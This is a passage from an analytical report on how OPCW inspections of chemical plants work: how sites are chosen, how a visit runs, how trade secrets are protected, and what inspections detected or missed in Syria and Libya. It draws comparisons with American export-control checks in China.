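| Maximum length | No general limit | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
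| Visits per site | According to risk | Two a year | Two a year | Two a year |
| Visits per country | No limit | No limit | Shared limit of 20 a year or fewer | Shared limit of 20 a year or fewer |
| Choice of site | Risk | Risk, with unpredictable timing | Weighted random draw | Weighted random draw |

The time limits leave out briefings and report writing, and the two sides can agree to extend a visit.

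On their first visit to a Schedule 2 plant, inspectors assess its risk based on how toxic the chemicals are, how much the plant stores and can make, and how easily it could convert to making weapons. The OPCW uses this assessment to decide how often to return. For the two lower-risk classes, a computer picks sites at random, with weights for geography and for what the OPCW knows about each plant. Sites already inspected under the rules for another class get less weight. This spreads inspections more widely, but a manager whose plant has just been inspected can guess that another inspection is less likely.

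The shared limit for a country's Schedule 3 and other facilities is

3 + 5 percent of the sites it has declared in those classes, up to a maximum of 20 a year.

A country with 100 such sites can receive at most eight visits a year, and one with 340 or more can receive at most 20. National figures suggest that this limit often determines how many inspections a country gets. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), 70 British declarations fell into these classes in 2024, which gives a limit of six. The OPCW made six such visits. India's combined total reached 20 in 2014 and 2017 and never exceeded that number, according to *Verification*, a guide from India's national authority, NACWC.

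The limit spares large countries an excessive number of inspections, but it also means that the smallest share of their plants is inspected. Inspectors can visit at most 9 percent of sites a year in a country with 70 sites, and at most 2 percent in a country with 1,000. A government that wanted to hide weapons work in an ordinary chemical plant would find it easier if the country had a large chemical industry.

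### One inspection, from notice to final report

When the OPCW chooses a Schedule 2 plant in India for inspection, its Director-General notifies the Indian government at least 48 hours before the team reaches the plant. The notice names the site and the inspectors and says when and where they will enter the country. India's national authority must acknowledge the notice within an hour. It then informs the plant and sends escort officers ahead to help the staff prepare.

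Several rules make it hard for a host state to delay the team. Each state must give inspectors multiple-entry visas, valid for at least two years, before anyone plans a particular visit. It can reject individual inspectors from the OPCW's list, but not after it has been told they are coming. After the team lands, host officials may check that its equipment matches the approved list, and they must help the team reach the site within 12 hours.

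Plant staff first brief the inspectors for up to three hours on the layout, processes and safety rules. The inspectors then follow the chemical through the plant, from raw material storage along the feed pipes to the reaction vessels, control equipment and waste treatment area. They choose what to examine, but they may view the reaction vessels only from outside and may not operate anything themselves. They would ask about a tank of undeclared raw material, or about unusually corrosion-resistant equipment that the plant does not need. The plant's agreement with the OPCW governs access to other parts of the site. Otherwise, the rules of managed access apply, which allow the host to conceal some things.

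Much of the real checking happens in the office. Inspectors use stock, production and sales records to draw up a material balance for the declared chemical:

opening stock + production + purchases = consumption + sales + losses + closing stock.

A plant that began the year with 20 tonnes of a chemical, made 100, used 60 and sold 40 should have about 20 tonnes left. If the tanks hold 12, the manager has to explain the other eight. The records could be false, but a forger would have to make the purchase, production and sales records agree with each other and with the physical stock.

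Inspectors can interview any member of staff, with government representatives in the room. An employee who knew of illegal work would be unlikely to mention it in front of officials. The government can object that a question is irrelevant, and if the team leader insists, the team submits the question in writing. Inspectors can record a refusal to answer in their report. They can also request photographs, which the host takes, and samples, which plant staff normally collect while inspectors watch. Sampling is the most direct way to find an undeclared chemical, but the OPCW used it in only six of its 200 industry inspections in 2024.

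Before leaving, the team discusses its preliminary findings with plant staff and the national authority, in a meeting that must end within 24 hours of the inspection. The team leader signs a written version of the findings, and a government representative countersigns to acknowledge it. The inspectors have ten days to write a confidential final report, which goes to the inspected state for comment and reaches the Director-General within 30 days of the inspection.

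The national authority then has to answer any open questions and correct the plant's declarations. In 2024, inspectors recommended adding information to declarations after 108 of the 200 visits. If serious doubts remain, the Director-General asks the government for clarification and, if that fails, informs the Executive Council, the 41 member states that supervise the OPCW's work.

An Indian company that refuses, delays or obstructs an inspection commits an offense under Indian law. By contrast, a chip factory in the validated end-user program in China needed the Chinese government's permission to admit inspectors.

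The OPCW also puts more labor into each visit. Its Schedule 2 inspections took an average of 18 inspector-days in 2024, and its inspections of other chemical production facilities took about eight. By comparison, the Chinese ministry sometimes gave American officers half a day for an end-use check.

### How rarely a plant sees an inspector

From 2015 to 2019, the OPCW made 241 industry inspections every year. The pandemic reduced the number to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021. It recovered to 160 in 2022 and 196 in 2023, and in 2024 the OPCW met its target of 200. In their November 2025 budget decision, member states approved 210 inspections for 2026 and a return to 241 for 2027 (OPCW, 2025).

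India wanted an earlier return to 241 inspections. In *Administrative and Financial Matters*, a statement to the Executive Council, it regretted the figure of 210 and said the OPCW could afford 241 without a larger budget. It added that member states had already decided on 241 in 2023. That decision may refer to 2025, because the mandate for 2024 was 200. Britain also supports restoring 241 in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026). Both countries are asking for more inspections even though some would be at their own plants.

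At the end of 2024, 5,072 sites in 80 countries were open to routine inspection. The last column below shows how long it would take to visit every site in a class once at the 2024 rate.

| Class | Sites open to inspection | Visits in 2024 | Share visited | Years to visit all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 2.5 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 5.5 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 37 |
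| Other facilities | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 32 |
| All | 5,072 | 200 | 4% | 25 |

Even at 241 visits a year, a full round of inspections would take 21 years. The OPCW visited Schedule 1 facilities at about thirteen times the rate of the fourth class, other chemical production facilities. Britain has had only one or two Schedule 1 facilities at a time, but they have received 23 inspections since 1997. Its other chemical production facilities, which have fallen from a peak of 153 declarations to 66, have received 93. The British Schedule 1 facility is at Porton Down, a government defense laboratory, so some states do admit foreign inspectors to military sites when a treaty requires it.

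The UK government (2016) tells plant operators that inspections are also intended to deter violations. Deterrence depends partly on the chance of a visit. If each plant had an equal chance of selection, a plant in the fourth class that secretly made weapons ingredients for five years would have about a 15 percent chance of at least one routine inspection in that time. A Schedule 2 plant would have about a 64 percent chance. The chance of getting caught is lower, because inspectors might see nothing wrong, and a plant with five days' notice could stop the work and clean up.

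A rational violator might therefore accept the risk of inspection at an ordinary plant. The OPCW's priorities are still sensible, since most of these plants are harmless and a weapons program would probably need Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals at some stage. But the fourth class exists because an ordinary plant could be converted to make weapons, and a visit every 32 years is a weak safeguard against that.

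The OPCW saves travel and gets more from its staff by combining inspections into one trip. In 2024, teams went straight from one inspection to another on 54 missions, and on 42 of those both sites were in the same country. However, a host that sees a team arrive for one plant might guess that a second visit will follow.

### China and the United States

The OPCW made its 500th industry inspection in China in 2024, according to UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office. That is an average of 18 or 19 a year since the Convention took effect. That year it also made 13 inspections of chemical weapons that Japan had abandoned in China. Chinese officials therefore have long experience of receiving foreign inspectors at sensitive sites.

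China accepts OPCW inspections of chemical plants on one to five days' notice, while BIS allows 60 days for an American end-use check. The pandemic may explain part of China's refusal of American checks before October 2022, since OPCW inspections worldwide also fell by two-thirds in 2020 and 2021. But by 2022 they were back to two-thirds of their old level, so the pandemic alone is a poor explanation for the last months of the refusal.

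China has better reasons to cooperate with the OPCW than with BIS. OPCW inspectors work for an international body to which China belongs, and they visit American plants under the same rules. China's chemical industry would also lose trade if China withdrew from the Chemical Weapons Convention, because member states may trade Schedule 2 chemicals only with one another. This ban applies to every non-member and does not depend on one supplier's policy, as the penalties BIS introduced in 2022 do.

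In the United States, BIS leads, hosts and escorts OPCW inspections at the plants that its chemical weapons regulations cover, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*. BIS also sought access to order books in Chinese chip factories. From hosting inspectors, it should know which requests worry a company and which ones a plant can meet without much trouble.

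The U.S. law implementing the Convention, however, lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The Convention contains no such general exception, so a refusal could put the United States in breach of it. Other governments could cite the U.S. law to seek a similar power to refuse data center inspections.

### Challenge inspections

Routine inspectors go only to declared sites, and a state that built a secret weapons plant would not declare it. The Convention therefore also allows challenge inspections. Any member state that suspects a violation can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member state, declared or not, and the suspected state has no right to refuse.

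The accusing state sends its request and supporting evidence to the Executive Council and the Director-General. The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which requires three-quarters of its members (31 of 41) to vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accusing nor the accused state may vote. Without those 31 votes, the inspection goes ahead, even if half the members oppose it.

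The accused state receives at least 12 hours' notice before the inspection team lands. The accuser can ask to send an observer. In its inspection request, the accuser proposes a boundary around the suspect site, and the accused state can propose a different one. While the two sides negotiate, the accused state must bring the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of landing, and inspectors can monitor the exits and check departing vehicles. The accused state must let them inside within 108 hours of landing. The inspection can then last up to 84 hours, under managed access.

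With the minimum notice, the accused state could have 120 hours (12 + 108) between learning of the inspection and having to let the team in, the same as the minimum notice for a routine visit to an ordinary chemical plant. Monitoring the exits makes it harder to drive equipment away but does not stop anyone from cleaning or dismantling it inside.

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since 1997, and the OPCW recorded none in 2024. The OPCW still trains its staff for such inspections, including how to negotiate access and interview witnesses.

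The risks to the accuser are a more plausible reason than the voting rule, which favors the accuser. A government that names a secret site may reveal how its spies found it, and the accused state may respond with a challenge of its own. If the inspectors then find nothing, perhaps because the accused state used those five days to hide evidence, the accuser is embarrassed and the accused can claim that the OPCW has cleared it. A state with strong intelligence capabilities may prefer to keep watching the site.

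States also have milder options. They can ask a suspected government for an explanation, directly or through the Executive Council, and a state that believes it is a victim can invite the OPCW to investigate. Ukraine did this in 2024 after an incident near the front line, and OPCW experts collected evidence there without challenging any state's sovereignty. An invitation gives inspectors access only to the inviting state's own territory, not to a suspect plant in another country.

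The threat of a challenge inspection may still discourage some states from building secret plants, because another state could always request one. This deterrent has probably weakened, though, because each year without a request makes a future request look more hostile.

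## How chemical inspections protect trade secrets

When governments were negotiating the Convention in the 1980s and early 1990s, chemical companies objected that inspections could expose their trade secrets. A plant's profits may depend on a catalyst, a temperature or a list of customers. Companies often keep process details secret instead of patenting them, because a patent publishes the invention and eventually expires. An inspector who followed a chemical through the plant could learn some of these secrets and pass them to a competitor.

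Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention had few precedents for protecting trade secrets during inspections. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) reviewed how earlier agreements handled the problem, including nuclear safeguards and the treaties on missiles and conventional forces in Europe. Of these, only nuclear safeguards regularly took inspectors into commercial plants.

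From the late 1980s, more than a dozen governments tested draft inspection procedures at plants on their own territory, and Britain practiced challenge inspections at its own military sites. The trials helped persuade negotiators that a host could hide a good deal and still let inspectors do their job. But most of the inspectors came from the same country as the plant, so the trials were a weak test of what a hostile foreign specialist could learn. By 1992, the draft treaty negotiated at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva had a separate annex on confidential information.

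### The Confidentiality Annex

The *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex) allows the OPCW to ask only for the minimum information it needs. If inspectors accidentally learn something unrelated to compliance, they may not record it or include it in their reports. Staff sign secrecy agreements that run for five years after they leave, and their duty not to disclose secrets continues after that. A government gets at least 30 days' notice before an OPCW employee receives access to confidential information about sites on its territory.

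In its detailed policy, the OPCW (2017) uses three levels of classification:

| Level | Harm that disclosure could cause | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to a state, a company or the treaty | General reports on verification, routine confidential letters |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports, facility agreements, unpublished details of production processes |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Samples, process diagrams, site photographs, lists of customers and quantities sold |

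A government chooses the confidentiality level for the information it supplies. If inspectors see something sensitive that nobody has classified, they must treat it as Highly Protected.

A document's classification level determines how carefully staff handle it, but not which governments receive it. All member states are entitled to each other's annual declarations. A company's declared production can therefore reach 192 foreign governments, some of which own its competitors. The OPCW asks governments how they protect what they receive, but only 123 had answered by mid-2022 (OPCW, 2023).

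### What stays at the plant

The most sensitive details are better protected than the declarations because they usually stay at the plant. Inspectors can study process diagrams and customer lists during the visit and leave them locked up there for the next team. The drawback is that analysts in The Hague cannot reexamine these documents later.

The OPCW and the host government negotiate much of the protection for trade secrets before a routine visit, in a facility agreement. The agreement specifies which areas and records inspectors may see, how they may take samples and which instruments they may use. Such agreements are standard for Schedule 1 and 2 plants and optional for others.

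Inspectors must give the host a copy of the information they gather. They may not take away anything the host considers confidential without giving the host a copy or getting its consent. Dust on clothes or equipment may reveal what a plant is making, so under OPCW policy inspectors may have to change clothes, leave personal belongings outside or clean their instruments. The host can keep a detachable part of an instrument if it holds secrets unrelated to the inspection or, as a last resort, keep the whole instrument. BIS's public rules for validated chip factories in China had no such limits.

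Despite these protections, the host cannot keep a fact out of the preliminary findings if inspectors still consider it relevant to compliance after consulting the host.

### Managed access

Managed-access rules limit what inspectors see during the visit. The treaty's verification annex sets out these rules most fully for challenge inspections, but they also apply in routine inspections to parts of a site that no facility agreement covers. The host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and turn off instrument displays. In exceptional cases, it may admit only one inspector to an area.

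The host may also ask the inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings or rooms to enter. Suppose a site has 40 rooms and the inspectors may pick any 10. If the illegal work is in one room, they have a 25 percent chance of choosing it. If it takes up four rooms, they have about a 70 percent chance of choosing at least one. The method is therefore better at exposing a large operation than a small laboratory. It also depends on the inspectors making the choice and the host being unable to move the work once it knows which rooms they want.

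A host that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern in another way. It might lift part of a cover or let them look into a room from the doorway. If a company covers a reaction vessel because its stirrer is secret, it could expose a section of the vessel's wall so that inspectors can check for unusually corrosion-resistant metal.

Letting the host cover sensitive items and offer other evidence of compliance works well when the host wants to clear itself. But a violator could offer irrelevant evidence and call it reasonable, and the inspectors could not make it remove the cover. The OPCW forbids governments to use confidentiality to conceal violations, but inspectors cannot always tell a trade secret from a violation without seeing what is under the cover. They can report that the host refused access and offered no adequate alternative, which other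 governments may take as a warning sign. No state has requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well these rules would work against a host accused of cheating.

### Searching a sample for listed chemicals

Sampling poses a greater risk to trade secrets than a tour does, because a little liquid from a pipe can reveal ingredients, impurities and by-products. Treaty inspectors need to learn much less than this from a sample. According to the OPCW's *Chemical Analysis in the Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, they test samples from Schedule 2 plants for "the absence of undeclared scheduled chemicals".

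BIS described the procedure in guidance it gave American plants in 2006 on OPCW sampling:

1. The inspectors divide the sample into eight parts. Two are for analysis at the plant and four are for outside laboratories if needed. US officials keep one, and they hold the last jointly with the inspectors.
2. A gas chromatograph separates the mixture into its components, and a mass spectrometer records a pattern for each one.
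3. A program called AMDIS compares these patterns with an OPCW library. It counts a match of more than 80 percent as an identification and displays only the chemicals the inspectors are looking for.

The inspectors learn whether a listed chemical is present without learning what else is in the sample. Their instrument can detect chemicals at about 1 to 10 parts per million but does not measure the amount of each, which also protects the recipe.

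The computer stores the full data before AMDIS filters it, so anyone who copied the original file could identify the other ingredients later. The plant can reduce this risk by using its own instrument, if the inspectors agree, or by keeping the inspectors' storage disk.

Each side also has to trust equipment that the other may have supplied. According to the OPCW, the host can exclude inspection equipment that arrives without authentication documents. The inspectors run a test mixture of known chemicals before the sample and again at the end of the day. If the instrument misses any of them, the inspectors can't rely on the result. This check would catch most faults, but it might not catch tampering that hid one particular chemical.

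BIS also proposes that plant staff analyze material from the same sampling point as soon as possible, with US officials present. This can help an honest operator explain a harmless impurity before it causes alarm, but it could also give a dishonest one time to prepare an excuse.

### What a restricted search can miss

Some companies insist on the restricted search, which can prevent analysts from fully identifying a sample's contents, according to the OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis*, a poster from about 2014 by chemists at its laboratory. The library then covered about 5,000 chemicals, but the schedules include families of related compounds with many more possible members. The software cannot match a banned chemical that is missing from the library.

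A search for scheduled chemicals also misses weapons that are not on the schedules. In 2018, governments proposed adding new families of chemicals to Schedule 1 after someone used a nerve agent that the schedules did not cover, and the additions took effect on June 7, 2020. Before then, an inspector who sampled such an agent could have received a correct report that it contained no scheduled chemical. A full analysis would at least have shown the unfamiliar compound, along with by-products that might have suggested how the plant made it.

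The restriction can also make false alarms harder to resolve, because analysts cannot use general libraries to check whether an ordinary compound is a better match. A company facing a false alarm may therefore have to either leave the suspicion unresolved or reveal more of its recipe.

### The American exceptions

The United States added its own protections. In April 1997, the Senate approved the treaty on conditions that included search warrants and a ban on sending samples abroad. Congress wrote both into the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998.

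An American plant owner may refuse consent to an inspection for any reason, and the government must then get a warrant. For a routine inspection, a judge must issue one if the government shows, among other things, that the treaty covers the plant and that the OPCW selected it properly, so refusals are unlikely to stop many of these visits. A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause, so the accusing state may have to reveal enough intelligence to convince the judge. The treaty partly allows for these warrant requirements by letting a host state take account of its constitutional rules on searches.

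The US president's power to refuse an inspection on national security grounds has no basis in the treaty. Under the US Code, it extends to "any facility in the United States", so it covers routine inspections as well as challenge inspections.

The ban on exporting samples matters when analysis at the plant leaves doubt. The treaty then calls for tests by at least two laboratories approved by the OPCW. In 2006 the United States had only two, one run by the Army and the other at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory. Even if both are excellent, a government that suspected the United States of cheating would have little reason to trust their results.

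The same law protects companies from their own government. An FBI agent accompanies each inspection, but employees of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies are not allowed to. Companies therefore have less reason to fear that a weapons inspection will lead to a pollution fine. The law also bars inspectors from seeing prices, research data, or sales data other than shipments, unless the Convention requires it.

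Amy Smithson, an arms control researcher, criticized the exceptions while Congress was debating the law. In *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1998), she predicted that other countries would copy them to refuse American requests for challenge inspections or block the analysis of samples abroad. She added that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had already accepted the treaty's own protections.

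The need to win votes is a reasonable defense of the Senate's conditions on warrants and samples, because the treaty might not have passed without concessions. The Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26, and eight changed votes would have denied it the required two-thirds majority. But this is a poor defense of the president's power to refuse inspections, which became law eighteen months after the vote. That power may have helped the implementing law through Congress, and companies needed the law to know how to comply. Smithson's objection to the power is stronger than this defense, because a government that refuses an inspection outright does not have to offer inspectors any other evidence.

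### The record on leaks

The OPCW recorded 40 confidentiality incidents between its review conference in late 2018 and 2022. Almost all happened because governments sent confidential material in ways that broke the rules. There were 17 in 2020, when the pandemic forced people to work remotely, and seven in 2021, after the OPCW reminded governments how to handle the material.

The OPCW's best-known leak came from inside the organization. In 2019, internal documents about its investigation of an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria, became public. The OPCW later concluded that two former inspectors had breached their duty of confidentiality. The leak concerned a disputed military incident rather than a company's secrets, but it showed that secrecy agreements do not stop someone who is determined to disclose information.

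Outsiders have also targeted the OPCW. In 2018, Dutch authorities caught four Russian intelligence officers trying to hack its wireless network and expelled them. In December 2021, protesters broke into its headquarters and entered a secure area, but the OPCW (2023) said that governments' confidential information remained protected. The organization keeps its most sensitive files on a network with no internet connection, and reports that it still faces extremely advanced cyberattacks.

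The treaty also created a 20-member Confidentiality Commission to settle disputes over breaches of confidentiality. By May 2016, nobody had asked it to settle one (OPCW, 2016). Its members meet every year to practice on invented cases. In the *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, Melono (2024) still spoke of what they would do "if called upon", and no real case is publicly known.

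The Commission's lack of cases is encouraging, but companies cannot easily use it. According to the OPCW, the Commission hears disputes between a government and the OPCW, disputes between two governments that choose to use it, and cases that the member states refer to it, so a company harmed by a leak would have to persuade its government to act. The OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, although the director-general can discipline them and, in serious cases, waive their immunity.

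American companies have a better remedy because they can sue their own government. Once a company presents enough initial evidence that an inspection exposed its secrets, the government must disprove the claim. The president must also report to Congress each year on companies that say they lost trade secrets. No successful claim is publicly known, but such losses are hard to trace because competitors rarely disclose where they got the ideas for improving their processes.

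Governments seem fairly satisfied with the protection. Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero reported that all five inspections in Britain in 2025, including one with sampling, ended "without incident or any unresolved issues", but the report does not discuss leaks. Britain's and India's support for more inspections is better evidence, because both would have less reason to want more if their chemical companies were complaining of stolen secrets.

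## What chemical inspections have detected and missed

The OPCW made 1,923 industry inspections from 2015 to 2024 and has not announced that any of them found a plant making weapons. Throughout those years, Syria, a member since 2013, was hiding chemical bombs and rockets from the organization.

### What routine inspectors report

The most serious result of an ordinary inspection is an "uncertainty", meaning a doubt about compliance. Inspectors recorded none at industrial sites in 2024, according to the OPCW. Eleven visits resulted in a lesser "issue requiring further attention". Three visits were unnecessary because errors in declarations had made the plants appear subject to inspection.

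The OPCW has published similar counts for earlier years. The counts below come from OPCW (2016), OPCW (2017), OPCW (2018) and OPCW (2019), each of which covers the year before, and from the report on 2024.

| Year | Industry inspections | Inspections with issues requiring further attention | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 241 | 10 | 4% |
| 2016 | 241 | 19 | 8% |
| 2017 | 241 | 23 | 10% |
| 2018 | 241 | 13 | 5% |
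| 2024 | 200 | 11 | 6% |

OPCW (2015) counted 22 industry inspections with such issues in 2014. OPCW (2014) reported uncertainties in two inspections in 2013, but that count also covers visits to weapons sites, so it may include no industry inspections.

These summaries do not describe the issues. Most were probably problems with records, since evidence of weapons work would normally count as an uncertainty and go to the Executive Council if the government could not explain it. The OPCW's confidentiality rules make the public record a little less reassuring. One of the eight states that have declared chemical weapons asked the OPCW to keep its name secret, and the annual report still calls it "a State Party". A serious finding at a factory could also stay out of the public reports, although a government on the Council would probably leak it.

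OPCW staff can spot a missing declaration without an inspection. The OPCW reported that, at the end of 2024, Tonga was the only member that had never submitted its initial industry declaration. An undeclared plant is much harder to find, because the OPCW chooses sites for routine inspection from the declared ones. Trade figures may contain a clue, but the OPCW can't always follow the chemicals. For example, seven members reported exporting Schedule 3 chemicals to three countries outside the Convention, where the OPCW has no right to inspect the buyers.

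### How much 1,923 visits can prove

Suppose that a fraction *f* of plants secretly do weapons work and that a visit to one of them has a probability *d* of exposing it. The chance that *N* visits to randomly chosen plants expose nothing is

(1 − *f* × *d*)^*N*.

With 1,923 visits, this chance falls to 5 percent when *f* × *d* is about 0.16 percent. If a visit has a 50 percent chance of exposing the work, *f* could be as high as 0.3 percent, or about 16 of the 5,072 sites open to inspection at the end of 2024. If a visit has a 10 percent chance, the limit rises to about 79 sites. The real visits were not random. The OPCW returns more often to high-risk plants, so the record is more reassuring about those plants than about ordinary ones.

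Nobody has published a good estimate of *d*, but the sampling figures suggest that it may be low for a plant with well-forged records. Inspectors took samples on 9 to 11 inspections a year from 2015 to 2018, six in 2019, only two in the next four years combined, and six in 2024. That makes 55 in ten years, or about 3 percent of inspections. On the rest, they had to rely on what they could see, what the staff told them and whether the records agreed.

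### Syria's declaration of 2013

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Until then, the OPCW had no right to inspect anything in the country. The government of Bashar al-Assad declared 41 chemical facilities at 23 sites, according to Al-Bab (2025), a website on Middle Eastern politics. In 2014, other countries helped take the declared chemicals abroad to be destroyed, and the OPCW eventually verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

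The OPCW doubted that Syria's declaration was complete. In 2014 it set up a Declaration Assessment Team, which questioned the authorities there about gaps and contradictions. As a result, Assad's government amended its declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research facilities, work on six more chemical warfare agents and a large quantity of munitions.

In May 2021, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council that sampling had detected an undeclared agent in large storage containers at a site Syria had declared. According to Arms Control Today's *Inspectors Find New CW Agent in Syria*, Nakamitsu said this could imply that Syria was still making chemical weapons.

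The special team established that Syria's declaration was wrong even though the government was still in power and often refused to cooperate, but it could not establish what was missing. Of the 26 issues it had raised, 19 were still open at the end of 2024, and these involved potentially large quantities of agents and munitions.

Other OPCW teams investigated the use of chemical weapons, and their work gave a further reason to doubt Syria's declaration, since a government that had declared and surrendered all its sarin should not have been able to drop more. In July 2020, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind three attacks in March 2017 and everything else it had withheld. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the member states suspended some of its rights in the organization. Syria still did not hand over the missing weapons. Assad's government was already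 under heavy sanctions, and it probably feared full disclosure much more than it valued those rights.

### Every room at Barzah

In November 2016, the OPCW's Executive Council ordered twice-yearly inspections, including sampling, at the Barzah and Jamrayah sites of the Syrian Scientific Studies and Research Centre. The OPCW chose the dates and had a right to "full and unfettered access" to every building and room, which its inspectors do not have in routine industry inspections.

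In the third round of inspections, in November 2018, the inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at Barzah, from a family of phosphorus compounds that includes ingredients and breakdown products of nerve agents. They asked the Syrian authorities, mostly by letter, to explain it. During the September 2022 round, they observed a chemical with both civilian and military uses and asked where it came from. When they returned in November 2024, the Syrians gave them no new technical information about the first chemical and nothing new about the second.

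Access to every room allowed the inspectors to find the two chemicals, but not to compel anyone to explain them. A trace in a laboratory may come from forbidden work, permitted research on protection against chemical weapons, or contamination years earlier. The inspectors needed truthful records or witnesses to determine which, and the Syrian government controlled both.

Inspectors also visited less often than the Council had ordered. Two rounds a year for eight years would have made sixteen, but the November 2024 round was only the eleventh. The OPCW canceled the twelfth, planned for December, because security was deteriorating, and Assad fled the country on December 8.

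### What the new government let inspectors see

Syria's new authorities let the OPCW begin visiting suspected sites in March 2025. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW had information that more than 100 others might have been involved in the weapons program, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). By May 2026, it had visited more than 20 locations and concluded that Syria might have to declare at least four of them. This suggests that many of the remaining sites will not need to be declared, although inspectors did not pick the first ones at random.

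Samples from buried, deteriorating barrels contained a chemical warfare agent, and further samples from them contained a second. Then, in May, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents, at sites in the north of the coastal region and in central Syria. Abdulghany (2026), in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, reports that the finds included more than 70 munitions and ingredients for sarin.

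*Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026), a report by the Syrian state news agency, describes bombs of the type used in two attacks in 2017 and rockets of the type used at Ghouta. Syria then declared another production facility, two storage facilities, a newly discovered ingredient of nerve agents and empty chemical munitions. OPCW inspectors confirmed the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August 2026, the first such destruction since 2014.

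The search is still going on. In early November, an OPCW team identified what it believes is equipment for making or using chemical weapons (Ibrahim 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). Later that month, Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification (Shatta 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*).

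Both the OPCW and the new government can claim credit for the May discovery. The OPCW had kept the question open for twelve years, and its inspectors went to places they considered high priorities. Syria's diplomatic mission said the country's own searches had identified the sites, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet. UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that the government had facilitated 32 inspector visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, and that Nakamitsu thought its help had made the breakthrough possible. Nakamitsu's account is the most convincing, because the OPCW had asked about missing munitions for years but found them only after Syria began to help.

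Russia, which had supported Assad, told the Security Council that the OPCW was assigning blame too quickly and had "long ago compromised itself". The new government has a motive to make the old one look bad, and the sites had changed hands before inspectors arrived, which are reasons to examine the origin of each weapon carefully. But neither fact makes the 2013 declaration credible, since Assad's own officials had amended it 20 times.

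Even a cooperative host can lose evidence. Syria told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a site near Aleppo, but the cylinders later disappeared. The Syrian army opened an investigation, which had not settled the matter by May 2026.

### Libya's undeclared shells

Libya's hidden weapons also came to light after a change of government. Muammar Gaddafi's government joined the Convention in 2004 and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent. Rebels overthrew it in 2011, and the new authorities told the OPCW they had found more. Inspectors visited in January 2012 and confirmed an undeclared stock of mustard agent and several hundred artillery shells made for it.

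The U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2019) accuses Iran of failing to declare chemical weapons that it transferred to Libya during Libya's 1978–1987 war with Chad. Comparing a seller's records with a buyer's can reveal a hidden transfer only if at least one of them reports it. If the accusation is right, both countries left the transfer out of their declarations, so the OPCW could not have caught the omission by comparing them.

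### Who catches illegal exporters

The OPCW cannot prosecute a company that sells ingredients for chemical weapons, so national authorities have to do it. In the 1980s, before the OPCW existed, the Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat sold Iraq large quantities of thiodiglycol, which Iraq used to make mustard gas. American customs investigators traced the shipments late in the decade, and a Dutch court convicted him in 2005 of complicity in war crimes.

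Three Belgian companies shipped isopropanol to Syria without the required licenses between 2014 and 2016. Belgian customs brought the case, and a court in Antwerp convicted the companies in 2019. Isopropanol is an ingredient of sarin but also a common solvent and disinfectant, and nobody has shown publicly that these shipments went into weapons. Isopropanol is not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, so the companies' sales would not have appeared in the trade figures that governments send to the OPCW.

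In both cases, investigators followed shipments without needing to enter the factory where the chemicals ended up. This method depends on the exporting country having a suitable law. By July 2025, 166 of the 193 members had reported passing legislation to carry out the Convention and 27 had not, according to OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). Only 130 had covered all the basic measures, which include controls on trade in listed chemicals and penalties for violations. Governments supply this information themselves, and customs officers may not enforce the laws.

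### American accusations against other members

The US government makes its own judgments about which countries are complying. The Senate required an annual compliance report as a condition of ratification (U.S. State Department, *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*, 2024). In its findings for 2017, the U.S. State Department (2018) declined to certify Iran, Russia and Syria as compliant. It cited Syria's continuing use of chemical weapons and the March 2018 nerve agent attack on two people in Britain, for which it held Russia responsible. A year later, it also accused Iran of failing to declare production facilities and riot control agents, and said it was concerned that Iran was developing drug-based weapons.

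The United States has since added Burma, for failing to declare a past weapons program, and has declined to certify China's compliance because of concerns about its research on toxins and drug-based agents. In 2024, it accused Russia of using the choking agent chloropicrin against Ukrainian troops.

These accusations rest mainly on intelligence and on evidence from attacks, and none came from a routine inspection of a chemical plant. Outsiders cannot check much of the intelligence, and the United States has political disputes with every country on the list. Still, the judgment on Syria's declaration proved correct. The accusations about research are weaker, because a laboratory may study the same compound for medicine, protection or attack.

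### Do inspections deter, or do inspectors look in the wrong places?

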